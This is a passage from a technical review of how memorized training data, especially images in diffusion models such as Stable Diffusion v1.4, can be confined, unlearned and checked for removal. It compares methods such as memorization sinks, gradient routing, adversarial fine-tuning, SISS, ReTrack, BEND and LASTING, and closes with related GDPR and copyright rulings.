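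To "unlearn" an article, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. The model lost facts found only in the unlearned article and kept those that appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without that article. They also tried to recover the Harry Potter books from a second model, trained on web text and those books. With the books' sinks turned off, optimized prompts extracted about as little text as from a model that had never seen the books, and further training on excerpts brought the text back no faster.

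This is the right comparison, and the 2024 image studies made no similar one. But turning off a source's sinks doesn't change the weights. A company that runs the model can keep the sinks off, but anyone who downloads it can turn them on again. For Wikipedia, the seed is the article's title.

The paper also describes a permanent version, which sets the source's sinks to zero, but the main experiments test only the switch. Permanent deletion would be hard to repeat because it also removes sinks that other articles need. Each article uses 1.25% of the pool, so each deletion removes 1.25% of the remaining sinks, and about half the pool would be gone after 55 deletions (0.9875⁵⁵ ≈ 0.50).

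### Confining a kind of knowledge

Gradient routing applies the same idea to whole subjects or abilities. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) controlled which data could update which parts of a network, then deleted the part that had learned the unwanted material. In one test, they trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them, routing the digits 0–4 to half of those numbers. A separate decoder trained on the other half could not reconstruct those digits. The test separated kinds of images rather than individual ones, but the network did have to produce images, not just label them.

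They also report an effect they call absorption: when they labeled only some of the unwanted data, the model tended to store related unlabeled data in the same region. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Articles labeled as biology updated only reserved weights, and some of the other articles ran with those weights set to zero, which presumably trained the rest of the model to work without them. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. After the reserved weights were removed, relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as for a model trained without biology and neighboring subjects. It took 13 million after RMU, a method that edits a finished model.

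Absorption would be useful for images because nobody can find every near-copy of a photograph on the web. It is unknown whether it works for a single photograph rather than a subject.

### No diffusion model so far

There seems to be no published diffusion model trained with example-tied dropout, memorization sinks or gradient routing. The nearest relative is the method of Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*. They train a separate model, or a small add-on to a common model, on each source of images. At every denoising step, they combine the noise estimates:

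ε(x_t, t) = w₁ · ε₁(x_t, t) + … + w_n · ε_n(x_t, t)

The weight w_i is the estimated probability that the partly denoised image comes from source i. Deleting a source's component removes everything the model learned only from that source. With the data split eight ways, average FID on three datasets rose only from 5.93 to 6.54.

This design completely isolates data, but only the data used to train the separate components. Golatkar and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2.1 for text-to-image generation, so anything that model had already memorized stays in every component. Using one component per source is also far too coarse for deleting single images from a collection of billions.

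Two other changes to diffusion training aim to prevent memorization rather than confine it, so neither leaves a known set of weights to delete. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) trains models on separate parts of the data and skips some samples based on their loss. *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (2026) controls which groups of images the model trains on at which noise levels.

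### What it would take for images

To use sinks in a text-to-image model, a developer would need to give every image an identifier. Ghosal and colleagues computed each document's identifier from its exact tokens, but the same calculation on images would give a resized copy a new identifier. All near-duplicates, including every variant of a shop's photograph, would have to share the same identifier.

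A developer who can group the duplicates can also delete them. Keeping them can help with text, since Ghosal and colleagues' models learned more from repeated stories with sinks than from stories shown once. But a fifth copy of a product photograph probably teaches an image model nothing useful, so deduplication may be the better practical choice.

Sinks also can't help models that have already been trained, including Stable Diffusion v1.4. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) applies a similar idea after training. It adds new parameters to a finished model, redirects the effect of corrupted training data into them, and then removes them. But like any edit of a finished model, it has to deal with what the original weights already store.

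Sinks could be more valuable as an experiment. Researchers could choose a few dozen images, reserve separate neurons for each and train a moderately sized diffusion model on data that includes many copies of them. They would train a second model on the same data without those images. After deleting an image's neurons, they would first run the test that NeMo failed, searching both models for adversarial embeddings that reproduce the image, as Kowalczuk and colleagues did. If the search reached the image sooner in the first model, some of the image would have leaked into the shared weights.

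If the search took equally long in both, the researchers would have a model in which they know where the image is stored, and which learned it along with everything else. The planted sentences in language models offer only the first of these. They could then restore the neurons and see whether NeMo and Wanda select them. (They would have to keep the reserved neurons of all the images on, because switching on one image's neurons alone would already tell the network which picture to draw.)

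Researchers could also run a hundred searches for triggers in this model, each starting from a random embedding. If the triggers were as widely scattered as in v1.4, even though the image is known to be stored locally, scatter could no longer be treated as evidence against local storage.

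## What removes a memorized image, and how can removal be checked?

The most thorough remedy so far for a trained diffusion model comes from Kowalczuk and colleagues, who also broke NeMo. They fine-tune the whole U-Net until the embeddings that used to trigger a memorized image produce different images. After five passes of this adversarial fine-tuning, the 50-round search for adversarial embeddings recovers only 2% of the verbatim images in Stable Diffusion v1.4. A longer search recovers many more, so it is doubtful that the fine-tuning removes them.

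### Adversarial fine-tuning

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack their own model and train it on the attacks that succeed. Here the attacks are triggers for a memorized image, and the model learns to respond to them with a substitute, or surrogate, image. Kowalczuk and colleagues make the surrogates by giving the memorized caption to a model pruned with NeMo. The pruned model draws pictures similar to the memorized image in content and style without copying it. NeMo only hides the memorized image, but that is enough here because it only has to work for the caption. They make several surrogates per image because training on just one could make the model memorize it instead.

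Each pass through the memorized images is an epoch. For every image, the training program does the following:

1. Search for a new trigger on the model as it now stands, using 50 rounds of DoRI. The search starts from the caption's embedding in odd epochs and from random numbers in even ones.
2. Pick a surrogate image, add noise to it, and measure the error of the network's noise estimate when the new trigger is the text input.
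3. Pick an ordinary image, add noise to it, and measure the usual training error with its own caption.
4. Add the two errors and adjust all the weights of the U-Net to lower the sum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the trigger has served for three updates, then go on to the next memorized image.

The loss for one update is

L = ‖ε₁ − ε_θ(s_t, t, y_adv)‖² + ‖ε₂ − ε_θ(x_u, u, y)‖²

where s_t is the noisy surrogate, y_adv the trigger, x_u the noisy ordinary image and y its caption. The first term redirects the trigger, and the second preserves the model's other abilities.

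Kowalczuk and colleagues left out each term in turn. Without the ordinary images, the search recovered no memorized images after five epochs, but FID rose from 14.44 to 30.96, and it reached 81.72 after 50 epochs. Without the surrogates, the search still recovered 98% of the memorized images after five epochs.

The running time on one A100 graphics processor is roughly

time in seconds = 20N + 10EN

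for N images and E epochs. For 112 images and five epochs, that is 2,240 + 5,600 = 7,840 seconds, or about 2.2 hours (the paper says about 2.5). At the same rate, 10,000 images would take about eight days, assuming that five epochs were still enough. This is far cheaper than training the model again.

### Other methods under the same search

Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search on models treated with three existing methods. Two of them erase concepts. ESD trains the model to steer away from what a prompt normally produces, and Concept Ablation trains it to treat the prompt like a related one. The third, SISS, which Alberti and colleagues introduced in 2025, targets individual training images by lowering the usual training error on pictures to keep and raising it on pictures to forget.

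| Method | MR, caption | MR, after 50-round search | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.11 | 0.98 | 13.45 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.29 | 0.97 | 16.03 |
| SISS | – | 0.39 | – |
| adversarial fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.02 | 13.61 |

ESD has the best FID in the table and stops most captions from producing copies, but the search still recovers as many images as the captions did in the untreated model. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that ESD and Concept Ablation fail because they train on a single prompt or its paraphrases. Too little training is unlikely to be the cause, since ESD ran ten times longer than in its original paper and Concept Ablation ran 15 times longer.

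The figure for SISS needs two corrections, one in its favor and one against it. SISS requires both copies and non-copies generated from variants of the memorized caption. Kowalczuk and colleagues could not produce both for nine of the 112 images, so they left those nine untreated but counted them in the total. If the search recovered all nine, SISS failed on about 35 of the 103 images it treated, or 34%. However, SISS started from a fresh copy of v1.4 for each image, so it never had to remove all the images from one model.

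The 0.02 for adversarial fine-tuning corresponds to two of the 112 images, although Kowalczuk and colleagues mention only one exception, a heavily duplicated picture. On v2.0, the search recovered two of 32 images. For template memorization, it recovered the foreground of 7% of the images, the same rate as for ordinary images in the untreated model.

The improvement in FID is probably noise. FID was 15.66 after one epoch, 13.61 after five and 15.16 after ten, and the headline result is the lowest of these. Other measures show some damage. In the PickScore ranking, the fine-tuned model had an average rank of 3.19, worse than the original (2.61) and even NeMo (2.97). It also scored below the original on all eight parts of a benchmark for following prompts, with the largest losses in texture and spatial relations. After another epoch of training on 80,000 ordinary images, its average rank improved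 to 2.74 and its memorization rate was 0.03.

### Searching for longer

The fine-tuning uses triggers found by 50-round searches, and the main test is another 50-round search. Kowalczuk and colleagues also varied the number of rounds in both searches, and started the test searches from random points as well as from the captions. The table gives the memorization rate after five epochs of fine-tuning.

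| Rounds per trigger in fine-tuning | Test: 50 rounds from caption | Test: 50 rounds from random | Test: 100 rounds from random | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 14.33 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 13.61 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 14.36 |

With 100 rounds from random starts, the search recovers about 32 of the 112 memorized images (29%) from the model behind the headline result. About nine of these could be false recoveries, since 100 rounds also reproduce 8% of ordinary images in the untreated model. The model's weights therefore probably still hold some of the memorized images, though these are harder to recover than after pruning. More fine-tuning slowly lowers the recovery rate, to 21% after ten epochs and 13% after 50.

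The model fine-tuned on 100-round triggers does much better, with a rate of 0.05 in the same test. That is below the rate for ordinary images, so at this search length there is no sign that the memorized images remain. However, the other two models became vulnerable, with rates of 0.27 and 0.29, when the test search was twice as long as the searches used in fine-tuning. Kowalczuk and colleagues did not run the equivalent 200-round test on the third model, and the result would be hard to interpret because 150 rounds already reproduce a quarter of ordinary images.

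Fine-tuning may also partly train the model to obstruct searches for the particular images it was meant to remove. After 50 rounds, the typical memorized image reaches an SSCD score of 0.36 in the fine-tuned model, while ordinary images reach 0.48 in the untreated model. If fine-tuning had simply made the memorized images ordinary, the scores should be about equal. Some of the difference could come from general damage to the model, which a search for ordinary images in the fine-tuned model would reveal.

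A model that resists DoRI will not necessarily resist other attacks, though Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that it should because DoRI is the strongest attack available. A search over starting noise, like those that found erased concepts, changes a different input than DoRI does, and the fine-tuning never trained the model against it.

### Did all the weights have to change?

Kowalczuk and colleagues say that dropping the assumption that memorization is local makes adversarial fine-tuning possible. But the method's success does not show that the images were spread over all the weights, because gradient descent changes nearly every weight it is allowed to change, whether or not the change matters. To find out how many weights mattered, they would have to fine-tune only part of the U-Net with the same triggers, and they report no such test.

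An experiment on the finished model would take less compute. Researchers could restore the original weights one layer at a time and repeat the search after each step. If the images came back only when certain layers were restored, the changes in those layers had been suppressing them. This would show where an edit succeeds, which can differ from where the information is stored, as Hase and colleagues found for facts in language models.

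As further evidence, Kowalczuk and colleagues cite the failure of LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Kowalczuk and colleagues used a matrix B with 128 columns and a matrix A with 128 rows, so the correction had a rank of at most 128. They applied LoRA to all the fully connected layers, and then to the convolutional layers as well. In both cases, the search could still recover memorized images after 50 epochs, though they report no rates. They conclude that memorization is distributed across the entire model.

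LoRA restricts the rank of the change but not its location. In a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs, BA can alter all 1.6 million weights, but not independently, because it has only about 328,000 adjustable numbers.

A local edit can have a low or a high rank. Deleting one neuron sets one row of W to zero, which is a rank-one change, so LoRA could in principle delete up to 128 neurons in every layer. Deleting scattered weights can require a much higher rank. Suppose an image depended on the 1,280 weights along the diagonal of such a matrix, all nonzero. They are less than 0.1% of the layer, but setting them to zero is a change of rank 1,280, far above LoRA's limit of 128. LoRA could therefore fail even if a tiny set of weights stored the image. It could also fail if a suitable correction exists but training does not find it.

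### Unlearning one image, or 48 at once

SISS is a method for data unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if certain images had never been in its training data. The simplest approach is to continue training on the remaining images. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works very slowly because training then rarely includes noisy versions of the unwanted image, the inputs on which the model has to change. Raising the training error on the unwanted image works quickly but ruins the model.

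ReTrack adds noise to the unwanted image a, giving x_t, and trains the network as if x_t had come from a different picture. For a picture r that the model may keep, the noise that would have turned it into x_t is

ε_r = (x_t − √ᾱ_t · r) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

ReTrack trains the network to predict ε_r for the ten allowed pictures nearest to a, with more weight on those more likely to have produced x_t. The path that led to the memorized image should then lead to one of its neighbors. A second loss term, the usual training loss on allowed pictures, protects the rest of the model.

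For Stable Diffusion, Shi and colleagues used a dataset that Alberti and colleagues had built for SISS. Alberti and colleagues had used the model to generate 128 pictures from each memorized prompt, then separated the copies from the rest, which became the allowed pictures. Shi and colleagues unlearned 48 images, each in a separate copy of v1.4, with 30 updates per image. Of the methods that preserved picture quality, ReTrack made the model's pictures least similar to the training images.

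*BEND* (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026) identifies a flaw in this procedure. In practice, a single allowed picture gets almost all the weight at nearly every noise level. This happens because ReTrack's weights fall exponentially with squared distance, which is summed over the 16,384 numbers in a compressed picture. Suppose one allowed picture's squared distance from the unwanted image is smaller than another's by an average of 0.1 per number. At the step where ᾱ_t is one half, the closer picture's weight is larger by a factor of about e^(0.1 × 16,384 / 2), or e^819. The added noise also affects the exponent, but typically by less.

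That picture is often a near-copy of the one the model is supposed to forget. Its SSCD similarity to the memorized image averaged 0.36, compared with 0.17 for all the allowed pictures. For ten of the 48 images it was above 0.5, which some researchers already consider copying. Someone who wants their photograph deleted could therefore find that ReTrack has only replaced it with a slightly different version.

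BEND trains toward the mean of all the allowed pictures, of which there are 66 per image on average. The mean is blurry, and training a model to match it exactly would teach the model to draw blurry pictures. Leghettas and Püschel therefore split the prediction error into spatial frequencies, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and weight them differently:

loss = ½ · Σ_k w_k · |e_k|²

Here e_k is the part of the error at frequency k. They found the weights by trial, repeatedly unlearning the images with one setting, scoring the resulting model's pictures and adjusting the setting. To avoid tuning on the test images, they used the weights found on one half of the images to unlearn the other half. The search greatly reduced the weights for fine detail, so a sharp picture with roughly the right composition counts as close to the mean.

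BEND unlearned all 48 images in a single model in under 50 minutes, after about 35 hours of computation to find each set of weights. The average SSCD score for the memorized prompts fell from 0.770 to 0.084. When Leghettas and Püschel trained ReTrack on all the images together, it reached 0.094, which was not significantly different statistically. BEND produced better image quality, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.64 for the jointly trained ReTrack and 0.79 for the original model. With both methods, pictures matched the memorized prompts less well than before, and one of three BEND runs still produced a single copy.

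Shi and colleagues tested the Stable Diffusion models with the memorized prompts, while the main results for BEND use each memorized prompt and a paraphrase. Neither evaluation included a search for adversarial embeddings. The results show that both methods work well when people type those prompts, which is also mostly true of NeMo and ESD. SISS is the only one of these data-unlearning methods with a published result under the embedding search, which recovered about a third of its images. ReTrack and BEND both train with each image's own prompt as the text input, so they may also leave other triggers working.

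### Images that come back without an attack

A company that honors deletion requests will change the same model many times. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether images removed early stay removed while the company processes later requests. They used a model trained on 30,000 photographs of celebrities and removed up to 300 of them one after another. An image counted as forgotten if the SSCD score of the model's attempt to recover it was below 0.7. The reappearance rate is

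images forgotten at first but recovered at the end / images forgotten at first

The table compares SISS and ReTrack with LASTING, a method that Kim and colleagues propose.

| Images removed in sequence | SISS | ReTrack | LASTING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 4.3% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 7.9% | 49.8% | 3.1% |

After 300 removals, half the images that ReTrack had made the model forget had returned without further training on them. The rates also depend heavily on which images are removed, and for three different sets of 200 images, SISS had rates of 5.5%, 20.5% and 14.5%.

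Kim and colleagues looked for a warning sign immediately after each removal. They searched for a small change δ to the removed image that lowers the model's denoising error L as much as possible, and calculated

recovery accessibility = (L(0) − L(δ)) / L(0)

If the error is 0.10 for the image itself and 0.06 for a slightly altered version, the score is 0.4. A high score means the model still handles the slightly altered version well. The score is useful for predicting which images will reappear, but far from reliable. In pairs of one image that later reappeared and one that did not, the image that reappeared had the higher score 67–75% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing.

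Before each update, LASTING finds the altered version of the memorized image with the lowest error and trains the model to unlearn that version. Like adversarial fine-tuning, it trains against the worst case a search can find, but it searches around the image rather than over text embeddings. Altering the image at random instead gave a reappearance rate of 23.7%, compared with 5.5% for plain SISS, so the benefit seems to come from the search. LASTING is slow, taking 16 minutes per image.

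The results for Stable Diffusion v1.4 are less clear. Kim and colleagues removed 30 memorized images one after another and tested each with its original prompt and a modified one. The reappearance rate was 22.4% for SISS, 6.9% (four of 58 cases) for ReTrack and 5.9% (three of 51) for LASTING. The difference between the last two is too small to show that LASTING is better here. In the final model, 56 of 60 cases were forgotten with ReTrack and 53 with LASTING. Kim and colleagues don't report searching for adversarial embeddings, which might have shown that many of the images that reappeared had remained in the model throughout.

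One of the control experiments by Kowalczuk and colleagues suggests as much. When they fine-tuned v1.4 only on ordinary images, the captions and the embedding search gave very different pictures of what was happening:

| Epochs on ordinary images | MR, caption | MR, after 50-round search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

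After ten epochs, the captions reproduced almost none of the images, but twenty epochs later they reproduced more than half. The search recovered over 90% throughout, so the images had probably remained in the weights while the captions' connection to them weakened and recovered. Testing only captions after ten epochs would have suggested that nearly all the images were gone.

### What a check should include

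A search over prompts cannot distinguish a removed image from a hidden one. The prompt search found no images in either the pruned models or the fine-tuned model, but the embedding search recovered 99% of the images after pruning with NeMo and 2% after adversarial fine-tuning.

The embedding search should start from several places. For the model fine-tuned on 25-round triggers, a 50-round search recovered 12% of the images when it started from their captions and 27% when it started from random numbers. Testing only from the captions would therefore have missed more than half of the recoverable images. Captions of similar pictures would be another sensible starting point, and a search over starting noise would test a different route.

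A recovery rate means little without the search budget, meaning the number of rounds and the settings of the optimizer. The same search should also run on comparable images that the model never memorized, using the treated model. For a budget of b rounds, the useful quantity is the excess

E(b) = R_memorized(b) − R_control(b)

where each R is the share of images recovered. With the published figures for the model fine-tuned on 50-round triggers, E(50) is 0.02 − 0.02 = 0 from captions, and E(100) is about 0.29 − 0.08 = 0.21. The second value is only approximate, because the control searches started from captions and ran on the untreated model. Reporting E for a range of budgets would show whether the treatment removed the images or only made the search longer. Once the search can reproduce most of the control images, even E = 0 tells us nothing.

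Each trigger must also be tested with enough starting noises. If a trigger reproduces an image from only 5% of them, the chance that none of ten generated pictures reproduces it is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. That chance is 44% for the 16 pictures per prompt that Shi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues generated, and about 4% for the 64 that Leghettas and Püschel generated. Before treatment, verbatim images usually appear from nearly every starting noise, but after a partly successful treatment they could still appear occasionally.

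The number of images tested also matters. If a search recovers none of 112 images, the true recovery rate for images of that kind could still be as high as about 2.6%, at 95% confidence. For 32 images, the limit is about 9%. A developer who has to delete a particular photograph should therefore test that photograph rather than rely on a method's average result.

Finally, researchers should check removal again after further training. After adversarial fine-tuning, the memorization rate was still only 0.03 following the extra epoch on 80,000 ordinary images. This was a mild test of about 625 updates at a very low learning rate, and the paper does not report a 100-round search afterwards. Later deletion requests, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, would be a more demanding test. Kim and colleagues also cite studies in which researchers recovered erased concepts by fine-tuning on the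 removed data or with unrelated prompts, a problem known as concept resurgence.

Removal is even harder to maintain when the model is trained further on related material. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe relearning attacks by Hu and colleagues (2025), which update a treated model on data related to what it was supposed to forget. It is hard to tell whether the model then recovers old information or learns it again. To distinguish the two in language models, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed training the model on some of the removed facts, then asking it about others that cannot be inferred from them. For images, researchers could remove 100 unrelated pictures, retrain the model on 50 and test whether it generates the other 50. If it reproduced more of those than a model that had never seen the pictures, the difference would have to come from information left in the weights.

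Training on the removed image itself always brings it back eventually, so this test is informative only about how quickly the image returns. If a treated model relearns the image in 20 updates and a model that never saw it needs 500, the treated model had kept most of what it needed to reproduce the image.

### Hidden and removed images in law

Whether an image is hidden or removed can matter in law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and blocking a caption may not satisfy it if the weights still hold the photograph. Leghettas and Püschel cite an order under the GDPR for Clearview AI to delete faces from its database, and a US order for Everalbum to delete models trained on users' photos. In copyright law, two rulings from November 2025 differ on whether weights contain copies. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High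 Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because the model does not store the works it trained on. A week later, in GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorized in a language model's weights were reproductions. Both were first-instance rulings, open to appeal. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a developer who distributes a pruned model might still be distributing copies, and a search that recovers the images within a few rounds could be evidence of it. Under the London court's reasoning, the pictures the model produces would matter more than what a search can extract from its weights.
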